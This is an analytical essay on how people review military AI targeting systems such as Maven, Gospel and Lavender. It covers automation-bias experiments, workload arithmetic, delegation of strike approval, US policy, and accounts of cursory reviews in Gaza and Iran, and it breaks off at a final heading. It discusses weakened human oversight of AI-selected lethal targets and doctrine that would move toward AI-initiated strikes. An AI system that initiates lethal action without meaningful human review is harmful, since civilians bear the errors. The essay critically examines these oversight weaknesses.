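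A mistake can still get through after a reviewer refuses it. The cannery case might go back to the analysts for newer pictures, or it might reappear an hour later before a colleague who doesn't know about the first decision. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching a given mistake. A single review lets it through one time in five. If somebody resubmits it after each refusal, for up to three reviews in all, it gets through almost half the time. A refused case should therefore include the reason for the refusal.

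### Why people accept wrong proposals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says it can lead even knowledgeable people to make obvious mistakes. Psychologists distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, the user acts on a wrong output, for example by approving a strike on a tractor labelled as a launcher. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the software gave no warning. For example, a school that opened last month may not be marked on the map yet, and a reviewer may take the missing mark as clearance to strike.

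In 2003, errors in the tracking and identification software of the US Patriot air defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also blame an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who later led the effort to make Patriot crews more vigilant, likewise describes a mix of human and machine failures.

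Wrongly distrusting the software can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Reviewers who simply learned to doubt the software would make more mistakes of this kind.

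Checking gets harder as the software gets better. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, so reviewers were unlikely to trust them blindly. Once most proposals are right, a reviewer can work for an hour without finding a mistake, and attention drifts. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of experiments, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The C4ISRNET opinion article *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that people whose only job is to approve a machine's actions also eventually lose the skill to supervise it.

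Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first and then came round to it fits this pattern. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), he ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little insight into why the software had flagged them. The account does not show that any of those targets were wrong, and rapid acceptance might be reasonable if nearly all the proposals were correct and somebody else checked them later. But a person who cannot see why the software flagged something has little chance of telling a good proposal from a bad one that looks the same. In the conversation with Bateman, Manson wanted to know whether people in this position would second-guess the machine or themselves first.

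Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, also makes checking less reliable. A reviewer who starts with a yellow box marked "launcher" tends to look for anything that rules out a launcher. A wrong label is more likely to survive that test than if the reviewer had to work out what the object is. Anchoring also favors the weapon at the top of a ranked list.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare and Its Implications for Behavioral Ethics* recounts an American drone strike, apparently carried out without AI, that killed ten civilians. The Air Force's inspector general said confirmation bias distorted how the operators interpreted what they saw. A chatbot could strengthen this bias. A military AI adviser warned Manson that, depending on how somebody phrased the question, a chatbot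 could supply several false reasons why a strike was "valid and legal".

### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After most answers, the researchers gave them advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and participants could then change their answers. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

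People changed their answer after 23% of the advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. People switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and more hidden features, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

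Switching answers is an imperfect measure of automation bias because much of the advice was correct. The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without a time limit, when guessing would average 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses little by following advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who is easily swayed than about how well a trained analyst would spot a mistake.

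In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and trust in AI.

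Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training and AI education explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The civilians came from nine countries and had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets were also about half as likely as the civilians to change their answers overall, so some of their resistance to bad advice may have been a general reluctance to change their minds.

The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was human. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Relying on that description was reasonable given what the cadets knew, but in this experiment it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A supplier's account of its testing could sway reviewers in the same way, even if the software does badly on the images they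 are reviewing.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44% to 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the cadets' count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with their first answer. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. The figure covers 516 trials for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they should have received any AI advice. If the count excluded rounds of agreement, the cadets would have refused almost nine out of every ten correct suggestions, which is hard to believe.

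Both experiments may understate automation bias in a headquarters. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, so they could not anchor on it, whereas Maven's users see the yellow box from the start. The advice was also often wrong, while real errors may be rare enough to make people less vigilant. Neither study tested errors of omission. However, real reviewers usually have more than ten seconds, more than one picture and colleagues to ask.

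### Fifty errors in a thousand proposals

An example with invented numbers shows what a drop in attention could do. Suppose the port headquarters receives 1,000 proposals and 50 of them are wrong. An unhurried reviewer catches 80% of the errors and a rushed one catches 40%. For now, assume that neither rejects a good target.

| | No review | Rushed review | Unhurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 0 | 20 | 40 |
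| Errors approved | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Total approved | 1,000 | 980 | 960 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 5% | 3.1% | 1% |

When reviewers rush, they wrongly approve three times as many proposals, but this is hard to detect from the approval rate, which rises only from 96% to 98%. A commander who saw that rise might well conclude that the software had improved.

If the software does improve, it can make up for worse checking. With only 10 errors in 1,000 proposals, a rushed reviewer would approve 6 of them, fewer than the unhurried reviewer approved with the older software. But at 80 proposals an hour, the reviewer would see an error about every 75 minutes instead of every 15, and might miss more of them. Even a reviewer who caught nothing would approve only 10 wrong targets, but the headquarters would have no protection if conditions changed and the software made more errors. In the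 snow in Ukraine, the success rate of Maven's algorithms fell to about 30%, according to Manson on PBS.

A higher volume of proposals, however, increases the number of wrong targets approved. If proposals rise from 1,000 to 5,000, the error rate stays the same, and reviewers rush to keep up, they approve 150 wrong targets instead of 10.

Reviewers also refuse good targets. If the unhurried reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of the 950 good ones, that adds about 48 refusals to the 40 errors caught, so more than half of the refusals are mistakes. This is a good reason to let analysts resubmit a refused target, as long as they bring new evidence and the next reviewer can see the first refusal.

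### How a shorter review can be a better one

Reviewers spend part of their time gathering information rather than judging it. Suppose a reviewer spends 16 minutes of a 20-minute review finding the pictures, the intercepted calls and the no-strike list, and 4 minutes thinking about them. If software gathered everything in 2 minutes, the headquarters could cut the review to 10 minutes and still leave 8 minutes for thought, twice as much as before. If it cut the review to 2 minutes, the reviewer would have no time to think.

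Maven's single map also makes contradictions easier to notice, such as a radar track that leads from a supposed launcher back to a vegetable market. The map shows friendly forces and civilian populations, according to CSIS. The faulty coordinates in Afghanistan would therefore have appeared on top of American troops, if the map had shown the troops' current position.

The work the software replaces was often poor. Manson told PBS that before Maven, people were watching perhaps 4% of the drone footage, so footage that now gets a quick check would often have gone unchecked. Large staffs with rigorous procedures also made terrible mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

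One of Maven's builders claimed that the ten civilians killed in the drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Another said an algorithm would never have taken the shot in a 2011 friendly-fire incident. Nobody can test either claim now, and both come from people who believed in the project. Kraus accepts that AI can spot civilians and warning signs that people miss, but considers its overall effect on civilian deaths unclear, partly because more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes.

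### Making reviewers catch more

Training has the most direct support of the possible remedies, although the West Point result does not isolate its effect. In the earlier experiment, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none, so a short course could make reviewers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. Practice on the reviewers' own system, with examples of where it fails, seems more promising.

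Screen design also affects how well people check. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs prompt users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. This suggests that the original photograph, marked "taken nine hours ago", would help a reviewer more than a paragraph justifying the software's choice. The software could also hide its label until the reviewer has said what the object is. That would reduce anchoring but take longer, so a headquarters might do it only for the cases with the most civilians nearby.

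Neither aircraft experiment tested written reasons, second reviewers, planted errors or hourly limits, and the case for these rests mostly on reasoning.

If reviewers have to write an explanation when they refuse a target but can approve one with a click, tired reviewers will probably approve more. A headquarters could instead require one sentence for every decision, naming the evidence that does not come from the software. Supervisors could check the sentence against the system's tagged sources. The requirement would lose most of its value if reviewers let a language model write the sentence.

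A second reviewer helps only if the two work separately. In the example with 50 errors, two rushed reviewers who each catch 40% independently would let 18 errors through, compared with 30 for one rushed reviewer. If the second reviewer simply goes along with the first one's approval, all 30 still get through. Even the independent pair does worse than one unhurried reviewer, who lets through 10. Two reviewers also refuse more good targets. If each independently refuses 5% of the 950 good targets and either can block a strike, together they refuse about 93.

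A headquarters could plant errors among the software's proposals to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, which it cannot learn from the approval rate. Airport security software already tests screeners by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. If the port headquarters mixed 20 false targets into its 1,000 proposals, a rushed reviewer would catch about 8 and an unhurried one about 16. Supervisors could see the difference within a day, without waiting for a strike on the wrong house. The planted errors would also give reviewers something to find. But they must resemble the software's real mistakes, and the system must remove every one before it reaches a weapon. Reviewers might also dismiss a strange but real target as another test.

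CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a summary of the 2024 research by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, concludes that organisational measures can work but that mishaps remain possible, especially when people are under stress. An hourly limit on cases would deal with one source of that stress. Suppose a rushed check takes 45 seconds, an unhurried one takes 5 minutes, and the unhurried checks catch 20 more errors per 1,000 proposals. Checking 1,000 proposals would then take about 83 hours of reviewers' time instead of 12.5. Each extra error caught would take about three and a half hours of an officer's time, which is worth spending to avoid bombing the wrong house if the headquarters has enough officers.

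## Delegating approval and deciding which cases need a person

Adding reviewers helps little if every target they pass must then wait for the same general's approval. A headquarters can also change who has to approve which strikes, and whether each strike needs its own approval.

### How far up a request travels

Who can approve a strike usually depends on the level of command, the type of target and the expected civilian harm. A company commander under fire can normally call in mortars on the people shooting. A strike on a power station or a ministry may need approval from the national government even if nobody lives nearby, because its effects reach well beyond the battle. For ordinary targets, the more civilian harm the staff expects, the more senior the officer who has to approve the strike.

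Sending a request upward takes time. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, writes that pilots reported waiting five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, explains that clearance comes faster where the operating environment is more permissive. A launcher that stays in the open for twenty minutes would be gone before an hour-long wait ended, however quickly software had found it.

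Suppose the port headquarters now has 240 strikes a day ready for approval. The staff expects no civilian casualties from 160 of them, one or two from each of 40, three to five from each of 20, and six or more from each of 8. The other 12 targets are sensitive in themselves, like the ministry, and always go to the port commander. A duty officer currently approves the strikes with no expected civilian casualties, the air component commander approves those with one or two, and the port commander approves the rest.

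| Rule | Duty officer | Air component commander | Port commander | Port commander's time, at 10 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule: three or more expected casualties go to the port commander | 160 | 40 | 40 | 6 h 40 min |
| Threshold raised to six | 160 | 60 | 20 | 3 h 20 min |
| Air component commander approves all ordinary targets above the duty officer's limit | 160 | 68 | 12 | 2 h |
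| As above, and duty officer also approves those with one or two | 200 | 28 | 12 | 2 h |

Raising the threshold halves the number of cases that go to the port commander. Delegating the ordinary targets reduces that number further but leaves the air component commander with more than eleven hours of approvals a day. This moves the bottleneck down one level, and it will disappear only if that commander delegates too.

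A threshold can encourage low estimates, because the staff that wants the strike also produces the estimate, and estimating five casualties instead of six can save a long wait. A strike under the threshold may still be unlawful, since two expected deaths may be excessive if the target has little military value. The worst problem is that a threshold sorts strikes by the harm the staff has foreseen. If a new school is missing from the map, a strike beside it counts as one of the 160 harmless cases and goes to the most junior approver.

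### More approvers, or more junior ones

The simplest way to reduce an approving officer's workload is to add a second officer of the same rank. Someone senior still judges every strike individually, but the officers may judge differently. One general might accept three expected casualties to destroy a launcher and another might refuse, and staff soon learn to hold requests for the more permissive one. The officers may also not notice that they have each approved a strike on the same street, or that two strikes, each reasonable alone, will destroy both bridges out of town. Software could easily keep a shared log of approved strikes, which would help them notice these combinations.

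Junior approvers often have more direct knowledge of the target. In Kosovo, the forward air controller who could release strikes on tanks was looking at the ridge where the tanks were. But such an officer lacks the wider context, such as the fact that a commander targeted in a house is also negotiating a ceasefire. A captain may also find it harder than a general to refuse a strike that the whole headquarters wants.

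Approval is delegated furthest in self-defence. Steckler notes that crews who come under fire may shoot back without going through the standard process. This works because the crews can see who is shooting and their own lives are at stake. Steckler asks whether an autonomous system could ever count as acting in self-defence, and points out that rules of engagement for such systems do not yet exist.

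### Approving a class of targets in advance

A commander can also approve targets before anyone has found them. The port commander might permit strikes until midnight on any launcher in the hills north of the river that has fired within the past ten minutes and has no building within 300 metres. If 40 launchers meet those conditions, the commander has approved all of them with one decision.

The commander now judges the class, but a person or software still has to decide whether each object belongs to it. Software can measure 300 metres and check the time of the last launch. It has much more trouble with a condition such as "no civilians present", which a commander may be tempted to add because it sounds safe. The more the description relies on things sensors can measure, the less judgement the crew has to supply, and the more the outcome depends on whether the commander thought of everything.

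Approving strikes in advance means that nobody weighs each case on the facts of the moment. If refugees start walking through the hills at nine in the evening, an approval that runs until midnight still permits strikes there unless somebody withdraws it. The military advantage can change as well. Destroying the first launcher may save lives on the docks that night, but once 38 of the 40 are destroyed and the crews of the last two have run out of rockets, the same expected harm to a shepherd's family could be excessive. A cap on the number of strikes or a short expiry time would force the commander to look again, though each renewal uses up some of the time saved.

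### Air defence, where machines have fired first for decades

Air defence provides the longest experience with letting a machine act unless somebody stops it. In the 1980s the US military fielded Patriot and the ship-based Aegis system with automatic modes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how, when operators switch these modes on, the systems engage incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves.

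In a hypothetical example, a missile travelling one kilometre a second is first detected 60 kilometres away and arrives in a minute. If tracking it takes 20 seconds and the interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach it, 15 seconds are left for a decision. If five missiles arrive together, one operator has three seconds to decide on each.

People still decide whether to switch on the automatic mode, and they set its limits in advance, such as the sector it covers and the speed and course that mark a threat. An operator then watches and can intervene, but nobody confirms each engagement. If the system misidentifies an aircraft, the operator may have only a few seconds to stop the engagement, and Patriot's accidents in 2003 showed that operators can't be relied on to do so.

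Delegating approval is still often worthwhile in air defence. Very few harmless objects descend on a city at a kilometre a second, and the harm from holding fire is obvious and immediate. Steckler accepts that full autonomy can save lives in a task like intercepting a missile aimed at a population centre, but wants people to weigh collateral damage. Steckler also admits that the line between defence and attack blurs. A front-line unit that attacks to push back an invader is arguably doing both.

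A strike on the cannery has none of these features. The cannery can't be identified by speed and course, civilians may be inside, and it will still be there in an hour. Moving such a strike from approval to veto also changes what happens when the supervisor is overloaded. Say 100 proposals arrive in an hour and the supervisor has time to review 40. If each needs approval, the other 60 wait or lapse, but if each goes ahead unless vetoed, those 60 strikes happen without anyone having examined them. With an error rate of 5%, three of them would hit the wrong target. In the simulator experiment with four aircraft, a veto did little to reduce operators' need to pay attention.

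### What the American rules require

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The original version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, as one that picks its own targets once activated. The current version, from January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

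Steckler calls this loose by design. The looseness is sensible, because what is appropriate for a missile 15 seconds away is not appropriate for a house. But the directive doesn't set a minimum for either. It also regulates weapons, so it doesn't determine who must approve a target that Maven proposes or how long that person must look at it. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own announcement, adds that those who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

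Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition, under which an autonomous weapon has at most a human on the loop once someone has activated it.

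Senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development begins and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary may waive either review in cases of "urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waivers and the ambiguous terms. Some Pentagon leaders, by contrast, saw the original directive's extra review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems, according to Lawfare. Congress has since tightened the waiver rules slightly by requiring the Pentagon, under the defence act for 2026, to report each waiver to the defence committees with its reasons and likely duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

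The Pentagon's targeting doctrine is moving towards less direct human control. A revision was approved in April 2026 but not published. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and its report, which ran in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, quotes a new chapter on the future. The chapter describes present systems as human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person initiates actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would leave the person to veto actions rather than approve them. It adds that the speed of future warfare and opponents' advances may require "completely autonomous systems".

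The same document warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it still makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. In the longer version, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" but did not explain which decisions are critical. The new chapter is a forecast, so it does not by itself authorise anyone to let software start a strike.

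On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. Searches up to early December found no published update, although the Pentagon could have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum calls for controllable AI systems and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, so a system that fires unless somebody stops it could meet the definition.

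Congress may write its own rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its target selection. The House committee's version covers many of the same issues but leaves more to the Pentagon. The House passed its bill in July, but the Senate bill stalled. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, and both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

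British targeting doctrine splits the decision into two questions, a distinction missing from the phrase "appropriate levels". According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike a target in compliance with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. In the Kosovo war, NATO governments in effect answered the second question themselves by voting on targets, which was slow. Having a policy adviser present is much faster, but the adviser can't speak for a dozen governments.

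### Which judgements to keep

People who want approval at machine speed can point to the dockworkers. If a rocket crew needs five minutes to set up, fire and drive away, and approval takes ten, the headquarters will lose the launcher every time and people on the docks will die. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the same reasoning to counter-drone equipment in a memo he signed in September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo concerns getting equipment to units and does not change the rules for using it. If the same arrangement applied to strikes, refusing would take more work than approving, and tired officers would probably refuse less often.

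They also argue that opponents will not wait. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman said that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI, and gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. The article gives no evidence of how far these countries have progressed. Such a weapon would also be little more advanced than a landmine, which another retired officer in the article says cannot tell friend from foe.

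An opponent's fast weapons are a good reason to automate the defences against them but a poor reason to hurry a strike on a fixed target such as a bridge. A headquarters could test how much speed it needs by counting how many past targets escaped while the strike was awaiting approval. If most were launchers in open country, approving strikes on that class of target in advance would solve most of the problem.

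Those who want a person to judge each strike argue that no formula can compare the value of destroying a rocket launcher with the lives of a family, so somebody has to weigh them and answer for the result. A person can also react to something no rule foresaw, like the four men who walked into the house in Iraq, whereas advance approval comes before those facts exist. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Senator Ruben Gallego argued there that taking people out of these decisions makes killing easier, and therefore going to war, so on this view some of the delay from human review is useful in itself.

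An officer can satisfy the rule by pressing "accept" every few seconds, so the rule would need to require a minimum of time or evidence for each strike. This is more practical than it may seem. The War on the Rocks essay calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the tempo widely cited for the war with Iran, leaves about 86 seconds per decision, but that assumes one person decides every strike. If 21 officers share the work in eight-hour shifts, each decision can have ten minutes. Armed forces have enough officers to do this, but they may be less willing to trust them with a decision previously reserved for one general. The choice is therefore partly between having a senior person decide and allowing enough time for careful judgement.

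The essay instead argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present model of oversight and also get the full benefit of the software. It proposes that allied governments agree now which judgements must stay human and rebuild the process around them. Its main example is a senior enemy commander in a compound near a site of great cultural importance. A strike would be lawful, but the commander is in touch with people exploring a ceasefire and is about to leave for an unknown destination. No calculation can settle whether to strike, and the proposal is meant to give a person time to decide such cases.

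The essay also proposes using AI for oversight. One system could remind the commander of precedents and of what allies will find hard to accept, while another argues against every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The essay concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time it saved, and that investigators must be able to trace afterwards how the software chose a target. The proposal is untested. If a school is missing from the map that both the critic program and the program it checks rely on, both will overlook it. Several targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg a more modest check that uses data from outside the military's own files, in which software compares a target with public sources such as Google Maps and flags anomalies for a person.

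Two studies of how armed forces adopt AI give practical reasons for redesigning how decisions are made. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that speed alone brings much, and think the software's real benefit comes from new workflows and changes to who can make which decisions. At the port, this would mean rewriting the table of who approves what before buying faster detection.

Steckler treats human decisions as a barrier to AI adoption, because a person at any stage limits how fast a mission can go, but recommends modernising oversight and keeping human authority over the use of force. One reason is that people won't use systems they don't trust, so removing checks to speed adoption could slow it down. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a US warship captain delayed installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

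For the port, a redesigned process might approve strikes on launchers in empty hills in advance and leave the decision on the ministry to the port commander, with a policy adviser present. The 160 strikes with no expected casualties are harder to handle because the strike that endangers the unmapped school would be among them. The headquarters could have a second officer examine 16 of them at random each day before the strike. If 8 of the 160 would endanger civilians whom the staff had missed, the sample would include at least one of those 8 on most days, though often none. The check would directly prevent few bad strikes, but a careful officer would find several such cases within two weeks. That would be enough to warn the commander that strikes in this category could endanger civilians, and the commander could then take back the authority to approve them from the duty officer.

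Human review requires enough staff to do it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach the department its responsible AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people and had filled three of the posts as of February.

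## What happened under wartime load in Gaza and Iran

A war can multiply the number of possible targets within days. Staffs using targeting software faced this workload in Israel's campaign in Gaza from October 2023 and in the American campaign in Iran from February 2026. Both militaries insist that people decided what to strike, and the dispute is mostly about how much those people checked the targets first.

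### Gospel and Lavender

Some Israeli officers saw human review as a problem well before the war. In 2021, one of them, using the pen name Brigadier General Y.S., published a book about a machine that could relieve the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving new targets. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, identified the writer as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, and reported that the army now had such a machine. The investigation, published in +972 Magazine and Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had first-hand experience of AI targeting.

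Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other facilities to bomb, while Lavender marks people as potential targets. The Conversation reports that a third program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they returned home, often to their families.

Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants, using signs such as frequent changes of phone or address. The army chose the score above which someone counted as a militant, and lowering that score produced more targets. +972 Magazine reported that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

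Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, described a similar jump in the number of places identified as targets. He said Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 in a day, half of which Israel attacked. The implied 730-fold increase compares routine work in quiet years with a peak during the 2021 fighting, and it counts targets that the system produced, not targets that reviewers approved. The other half might have failed review, or Israel might have had no aircraft to spare.

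### Twenty seconds for a name

According to Abraham, officers at first checked Lavender's choices against other intelligence. About two weeks into the war the army examined a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% of them correct, and gave sweeping approval to use the lists. From then on, officers did not have to find out why the machine had marked someone or look at the raw data. One source spent about 20 seconds making sure each target was male before authorising a bombing.

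Checking a target's sex could catch some mistakes. Hamas's military wing has few women, so a woman on the list was probably there by mistake, perhaps because a militant had given her his old phone. But a policeman, or a man with the same name as a militant, would pass the check. If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there, and the check would have removed few of the men among them.

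Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it would have taken 12,333 hours, or about a month of daily eight-hour shifts for 51 people. Analysts who can read intercepted Arabic are scarce in a war, but an army that had just called up hundreds of thousands of reservists could probably have found 51 reviewers. A staff shortage therefore doesn't fully explain the 20-second reviews. One of the officers gave another reason, that the army did not think junior militants were worth the manpower and time.

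The officers also described fixed limits on civilian deaths. Two said that in the first weeks the army allowed a strike on a junior militant marked by Lavender to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. Several times it authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander. Such a limit makes approval much quicker, because an officer only has to compare the estimated civilian deaths with it. But a strike within the limit can still be disproportionate, and 15 civilian deaths could easily be excessive if the target is a junior fighter of little importance.

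The Israeli military rejects much of this. It has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, but says the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In its reply to Abraham, the military called the systems auxiliary tools and said an analyst must independently examine every target and verify that it is lawful. It has also denied approving civilian harm by category and says it assesses each strike separately.

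Some of the disagreement may arise because one side is describing the rules and the other is describing practice. A directive can require an independent examination, and an officer with hundreds of names to review can complete one in 20 seconds. The officers spoke from direct experience, and several agreed on the sweeping approval, but the 20-second figure is one officer's account of their own work. Nobody outside the military can tell how many of the 37,000 names were reviewed that quickly, or whether someone else had checked them earlier.

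### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, all hit with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That averages 342 a day, which fits an estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026) that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

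It is hard to say how much of this pace was due to AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command, which ran the campaign, called it nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Both can be right only if they measured different things, because Cooper's comparison implies that the military managed more than half as much in 2003, before Maven existed, and CSIS's implies that it could have managed only a tenth. Manson told Hendrix that the 1,000 strikes need not be the result of AI at all.

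The highest reported figure is 5,000 targets a day, which one intelligence official told Manson language models had made possible. Some accounts describe these as targets processed, but *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, says the United States could "identify and hit" that many. At that rate, the whole 38-day campaign would have taken less than three days. In Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said the command had built a system that could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, "with the capacity to do even more". The first day in Iran supports Kurilla's figure of 1,000, but no published daily strike count comes close to 5,000.

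Review on that scale takes fewer people than one might expect. The labour estimate below assumes 20 minutes per target, the figure used earlier for the port.

| Targets a day | Origin of the figure | Posts filled day and night | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 | Average over 38 days | 5 | 15 |
| 1,000 | First 24 hours in Iran | 14 | 42 |
| 5,000 | One official's claim | 69 | 208 |

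The table assumes one reviewer per target. In practice, several people review each one. If an analyst, an imagery specialist, a targeting officer, a lawyer and a commander each spent 20 minutes on a target, the first day would have needed 69 posts instead of 14. A large command could still fill that many. The two intelligence agencies that supply most of the data have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with such headquarters, according to The New York Times (2026). It is harder to find that many lawyers and commanders.

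### Old targets and new ones

The published totals count targets struck. The Pentagon has not said how many candidates the software proposed, how many of them people approved, or how many approved strikes never took place. The totals also do not separate targets chosen before the war from those found during it, which need review at very different times.

Central Command keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, along with no-strike lists, and its strike orders typically look two days ahead, according to Hvylya. So many of the first day's targets were probably on file long before the war. But Manson told Bateman that many targets would have been on the move or might not have been on any list.

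For targets already on file, the 333 hours of review can be spread over the month before the war, which comes to 11 hours a day, or work for two people. But such a review goes out of date, so someone has to check again shortly before the strike, and in late February there was little time for that. The opening day tested how well the command kept its files and how much it could re-check at the last moment. The later weeks, when more targets were found during the fighting, would be better evidence of how review works under pressure, but less is known about them.

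U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Kurilla said that more data created a need for more people to review and approve targets. Neither said how long reviewers spent on each target, and Hegseth's statement would be true whether an officer studied a folder for an hour or clicked "accept" after five seconds.

### The school at Minab

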